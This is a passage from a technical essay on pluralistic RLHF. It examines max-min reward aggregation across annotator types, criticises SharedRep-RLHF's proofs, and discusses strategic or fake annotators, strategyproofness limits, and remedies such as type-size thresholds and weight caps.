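On films, cutting the minority's share from 20% to 1% lowered its score by 12% with separate reward models and by 5% with the shared one. With a 1% minority and separate models, the majority also did badly, scoring 0.445 compared with 0.848 under the true rewards, even though its own reward model had 99% of the data. This is probably because max-min trains the policy on whichever type looks worst off, so a badly fitted minority reward misdirects training for everyone.

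Scarce data probably explains only part of the minority's shortfall from the true-reward policy. If the error fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, 20 times as much data would make it about 4.5 times smaller. The shortfall fell only from 0.218 to 0.135, a factor of 1.6.

The math results are less favorable to sharing. Separate models served the minority better at 15% and 20%, and the shared model's score tended to fall as the minority supplied more data. Mukherjee and colleagues report error margins of 0.002 to 0.004, but these seem to cover only the scoring of test responses, so differences between training runs could easily be larger.

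In a third test, on chat dialogues, the majority was the worse-off group. Sharing raised the 1% minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasize the minority's gain, but the result is worse by the max-min criterion.

**The remedy.** SharedRep-RLHF gives group $u$ the reward

$$r_u(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y),\, B\,w_u\rangle,$$

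where $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features and the $K$ columns of $B$ represent traits that all groups share. The weights $w_u$ are non-negative and sum to one, so each group's reward is an average of the $K$ traits. The method fits $B$ and all the weights together on everyone's comparisons. It then applies max-min after subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, which it computes from the pooled data. The penalty is the same for every group, so the policy is no more cautious about a group with little data.

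With separate models, the error bound for group $u$ shrinks as $\sqrt{d/N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the group's number of comparisons. Mukherjee and colleagues claim that sharing replaces $N_u$ with the total, $N$, but this can't be true in general. With two groups and $K=2$, one column of $B$ can hold the majority's weight vector and the other the minority's. The best joint fit is then identical to the two separate fits, so the majority's data contribute nothing to the minority's reward.

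The proof wrongly treats every group's estimation error as the same vector. Its argument supports a bound on the average squared error across groups, weighted by size. A group with 1% of the data could have a squared error 100 times that average, so its own bound depends on $N_u$ again. Sharing can still reduce the data needed when many groups combine a few traits. The experiments had two groups and used $K=2$ for films and $K=16$ for math, so their gains probably came from the training process, for instance from stopping before the best fit.

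Another theorem gives a lower bound on how much more a group loses with separate models than with the shared one, if the two resulting policies differ. The bound depends on a constant defined as the smallest reward gap over all allowed reward functions. Those functions include the one that is zero everywhere, so the constant is zero.

The last theorem, that max-min needs extra comparisons to identify the worst-off group, up to the order of $1/\Delta^4$, relies on a false lemma. Here $\Delta$ is the difference in entropy, a measure of randomness, between the worst-off group's best policy and that of the closest other group. The lemma is that the worst-off group is always the one whose best policy is most random, but adding 5 to all of a group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing anyone's best policy. The $2\varepsilon$ bound above also shows that identifying the worst-off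 group is unnecessary, because confusing two nearly tied groups does little harm.

### Minorities inside a type

The max-min guarantee applies to a type's average reward, so a member can get much less than that average. If person $i$'s expected reward differs from their type's by at most $\delta_i$ under every policy, that person gets at least the lowest type's reward minus $\delta_i$, but nothing in the method keeps $\delta_i$ small.

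Suppose 80% of annotators pick the long response 90% of the time. The other 20% belong to a second type. Three-quarters of them pick the short response 90% of the time, but the remaining quarter, 5% of all annotators, side with the majority on this question. The second type as a whole picks the short response 70% of the time, so its fitted reward favors short responses. With $\beta = 1$ and an even reference policy, the single-reward baseline gives the long response 78% of the time. Max-min, with each type's rewards centered on zero, protects the second type by giving the long response only 50% of the time, which leaves the dissenting 5% worse off.

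*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) attributes poor alignment with minorities to averaging during reward learning, and lists its fixed clusters as a limitation. This limitation matters because each cluster averages its members' preferences, as the single-reward baseline does. An evaluation that scores only whole groups, as *APPA* does, also misses poor alignment with minorities within a group.

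A result by Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, shows how much dissent can weaken a guarantee. They study groups that a developer names in advance, with utilities between 0 and 1 and one comparison per person. Let $W_k^*$ be the highest average utility that group $k$ can get from one fixed distribution over responses, and let $\mathrm{Res}_k$ be the further gain if every member could get their own favorite. Their policy gives the group at least

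$$W_k^* - (c_s - 1)\,\mathrm{Res}_k - \text{statistical error}, \qquad c_s = \frac{s\,(1+e^{-s})}{2\,(1-e^{-s})},$$

where $s$ is how consistently people choose. At $s=5$, $c_s$ is 2.53. If all members give the same response a utility of 1, the guarantee is 1 before statistical error. If a quarter of them instead value only another response, $W_k^*$ falls to 0.75, $\mathrm{Res}_k$ rises to 0.25, and the guarantee drops to 0.37.

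The groups can overlap, so a developer could specify both the 20% type and the dissenting 5% as groups. The error grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it also depends on how many members each group has. With four responses, ten groups and 95% confidence, the error bound is uninformative for groups with fewer than about 2,700 members. In a test on ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion (its best achievable welfare divided by the welfare it received) was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback. The method serves different responses to different groups and needs to know each user's membership, so it doesn't solve the problem for one shared policy.

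Splitting the type in two would reduce $\delta_i$ but increase the reward error. If the type has 200 members and 50 dissent, a separate type for the dissenters would have about twice the standard error of the original. If $K$ is too small to allow the split, the dissenters do not appear in the minimum, and the bound on the max-min policy does not cover them.

Misassigning even a small fraction of the other annotators can also dilute a small type. If a type has a 5% share, wrongly assigning 5.3% of the other annotators to it makes outsiders half of the fitted type. If the members pick the short response 90% of the time and the outsiders pick it 10% of the time, the fitted reward gap is then zero. With more outsiders, the fitted reward favors the response the type's real members dislike.

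### When a small cluster steers the policy

The least favorable weights ignore group size, so max-min can lower most people's reward to help a very small group. Suppose the B type in the two-response example makes up 1% of annotators. Compared with maximizing expected utility, max-min raises each B member's reward by 0.54 and lowers everyone else's by 1.09. Some people would accept that tradeoff if EM has found a real minority, but max-min makes the same tradeoff if EM has found 20 accounts that belong to one person.

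Careless annotators can do even more damage. Suppose the developer subtracts each type's mean reward under the reference policy, and one type answers at random. That type's fitted reward is flat, so its expected reward is zero under every policy. The lowest expected reward across types then can't exceed zero, and the KL penalty is positive for every policy except the reference. The max-min solution is therefore the reference policy, so a single type that answers at random, however few annotators it has, cancels all the preference training. Minimax regret avoids this because a type with a flat reward has zero regret under every policy.

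Coordinated annotators can make their preferences look extreme by always choosing the same way. Suppose the B type always picks B, which raises its fitted gap from 1 to 11. The table shows the B type's true reward at $\beta = 1$.

| Rule and scale | Honest choices | Always picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min, disliked response fixed at 0 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Max-min, preferred response fixed at 1 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
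| Max-min, reference mean subtracted | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Minimax regret | 0.32 | 0.86 |

Annotators who exaggerate their preferences can help themselves, hurt themselves or change nothing, depending on how the rewards are scaled, which the comparisons don't determine. Minimax regret isn't affected by annotators who answer at random, but it gives a large advantage to those who exaggerate.

### What strategyproofness costs

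A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by reporting false preferences, whatever the others report. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove by example that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof. Response A is worth 1/2 to each of two annotators, and response B is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second. Max-min picks A. If the first annotator falsely reports that A is worth 0, max-min picks B, and the first annotator gets 3/4 instead of 1/2.

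The example assumes perfect estimates, no KL penalty and a policy that always gives the same response. If the policy can mix responses, it gives B 57% of the time after the lie. The first annotator still gains, ending at 0.64, and the second falls to 0.43.

With fitted types, one annotator's lies matter only as far as they change a type's reward, and a small type's reward is the easiest to change. Five coordinated accounts that join a type of 20 annotators supply a fifth of its comparisons, but they would supply only 0.25% in a type of 2,000.

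Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that one liar can reduce average welfare almost to zero under the reward-based method of Zhong and colleagues. The liar claims to strongly prefer a feature that nobody cares about but that the liar's favorite response has. The example works only if the claimed preference is as strong as everyone else's combined, so giving all preference vectors the same length would prevent it. They don't prove a similar result for max-min.

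Removing the incentive to lie can greatly reduce average welfare. Their main theorem shows that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with $k$ annotators achieves at most $1/k$ of the best average welfare, even with unlimited data. With 20 annotators, that is 5%. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that a strategyproof rule either follows one fixed voter or always chooses between the same two options. A version of the theorem for random rules also allows lotteries over such rules, but these do no better in the worst case.

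They get around this limit by adding assumptions and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works in three steps:

1. Fit a linear reward to each annotator's $n$ comparisons and build a confidence set around it.
2. Take the median weight on each feature, for every combination of rewards in the confidence sets.
3. Choose the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favorable of those medians.

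If $k$ annotators each provide $n$ comparisons, an annotator can gain at most about $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$ by lying, where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ measures how well that person's comparisons cover all possible policies. The policy's average welfare falls short of the best by about $\sqrt{d/k} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\kappa^*$ measures coverage of the best policy. Doubling the number of annotators therefore requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term constant.

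The algorithm assumes that a policy can set the average of every feature independently, which is unrealistic for text, where length and detail usually increase together. The welfare bound also assumes that the median approaches the average as annotators are added, which is true only when the two coincide in the population. If 80% of people have a weight of 1 on some feature and 20% have −4, the average is 0 and the median is 1. The median resists manipulation because it does not depend on how extreme the 20% are, so it also fails to reflect the strength of their preferences when they report them honestly.

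Park and colleagues propose charges, which avoid the $1/k$ limit because it applies only to methods without payments. The combined opinion then maximizes total welfare before payments, provided that annotators value money on a common scale. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical and that annotators care about the final policy rather than an intermediate estimate.

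Testing for manipulation has limits too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews auction systems that learn to discourage lying by searching for profitable lies during training. A weak search can miss them, so a system that looks safe in training may fail against a better attack. A developer who simulates dishonest annotators can miss profitable lies in the same way.

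### Which types deserve a guarantee

The argument for ignoring a group's size is that a minority can't outvote the majority and has no other protection, so a guarantee that shrank with its numbers would protect the smallest groups least, when they need it most. But this argument applies to people who share an interest, and EM groups annotators who make similar choices. A cluster might be a religious minority, people who dislike bullet points, or a group of paid accounts, and the max-min formula treats them all the same way.

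Some preferences are also poor candidates for protection because of their content. A type might want the model to insult another group, and under max-min its dissatisfaction would count as a reason to do so. Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), excluded preferences based on sadism, envy or malice from his social average. Excluding them is at least as important under max-min, where one such type can dominate the objective. However, a majority may call a minority's preferences malicious because it dislikes them.

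*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says the central welfare question is whose preferences to align to, and notes that contractors don't necessarily represent society. Max-min can protect the worst-off annotators and still neglect users whose tastes no annotator shares.

A type's size alone seems a poor test of whether it should get a guarantee. A better test is whether the type is real, whether the policy has serious consequences for its members, and whether satisfying them requires harming others. Comparisons can help determine only the first of these.

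### Remedies and the protection they give up

**A minimum type size** removes the types whose rewards are least certain. Estimating a reward gap of 1 on a common question with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 127 members. The threshold should be a number of members rather than a share, so that recruitment can bring a real minority above it. Until then, people in types below the threshold have no guarantee. A group of 127 fake accounts could also meet the threshold.

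**A cap on weights** limits a type's influence in proportion to its size. If the weight on each type can't exceed its share divided by $\alpha$, max-min becomes

$$\max_\pi \Big[\min_{\lambda_k \le \eta_k/\alpha} \sum_k \lambda_k V_k(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big],$$

where the weights still sum to one. The inner minimum is the average reward of the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ of annotators. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives expected utility, and setting $\alpha$ to the smallest type's share or less gives max-min. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the B type in the two-response example keeps its full 0.67 if it makes up 10% of annotators, but gets 0.38 at 5% and 0.15 at 1%. The cap therefore withdraws protection from the smallest minorities, but it also limits what a few fake accounts can do.

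*Projection Optimization* (2025) offers another softer rule, from a family of aggregation rules that has max-min as its extreme case. Each group can set a target for its expected rewards, and training minimizes a weighted sum of the groups' squared distances from their targets. Squaring gives large shortfalls extra influence, but training can still favor a group with a large weight over one with a small weight.

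**Using regret instead of reward** removes the influence of types that no policy can help. It also removes any special priority for a type whose best available response is poor, and the table above shows how much a group can gain by exaggerating. A developer who uses regret should limit the size of fitted reward gaps, although this also understates truly intense preferences.

In **deliberation over admissible types**, a panel of people could look at the comparisons on which a type differs most from the others, hear from some of its members, and decide whether it should enter the minimum. This is the only one of these remedies that can distinguish a malicious type from a vulnerable one. But it gives up the automatic protection that makes max-min attractive, because a minority the panel dislikes or fails to understand can lose its guarantee. Requiring the panel to cite harm to others before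 it excludes a type would reduce that risk. The panel would still not consider a minority that EM never separated from the other annotators.
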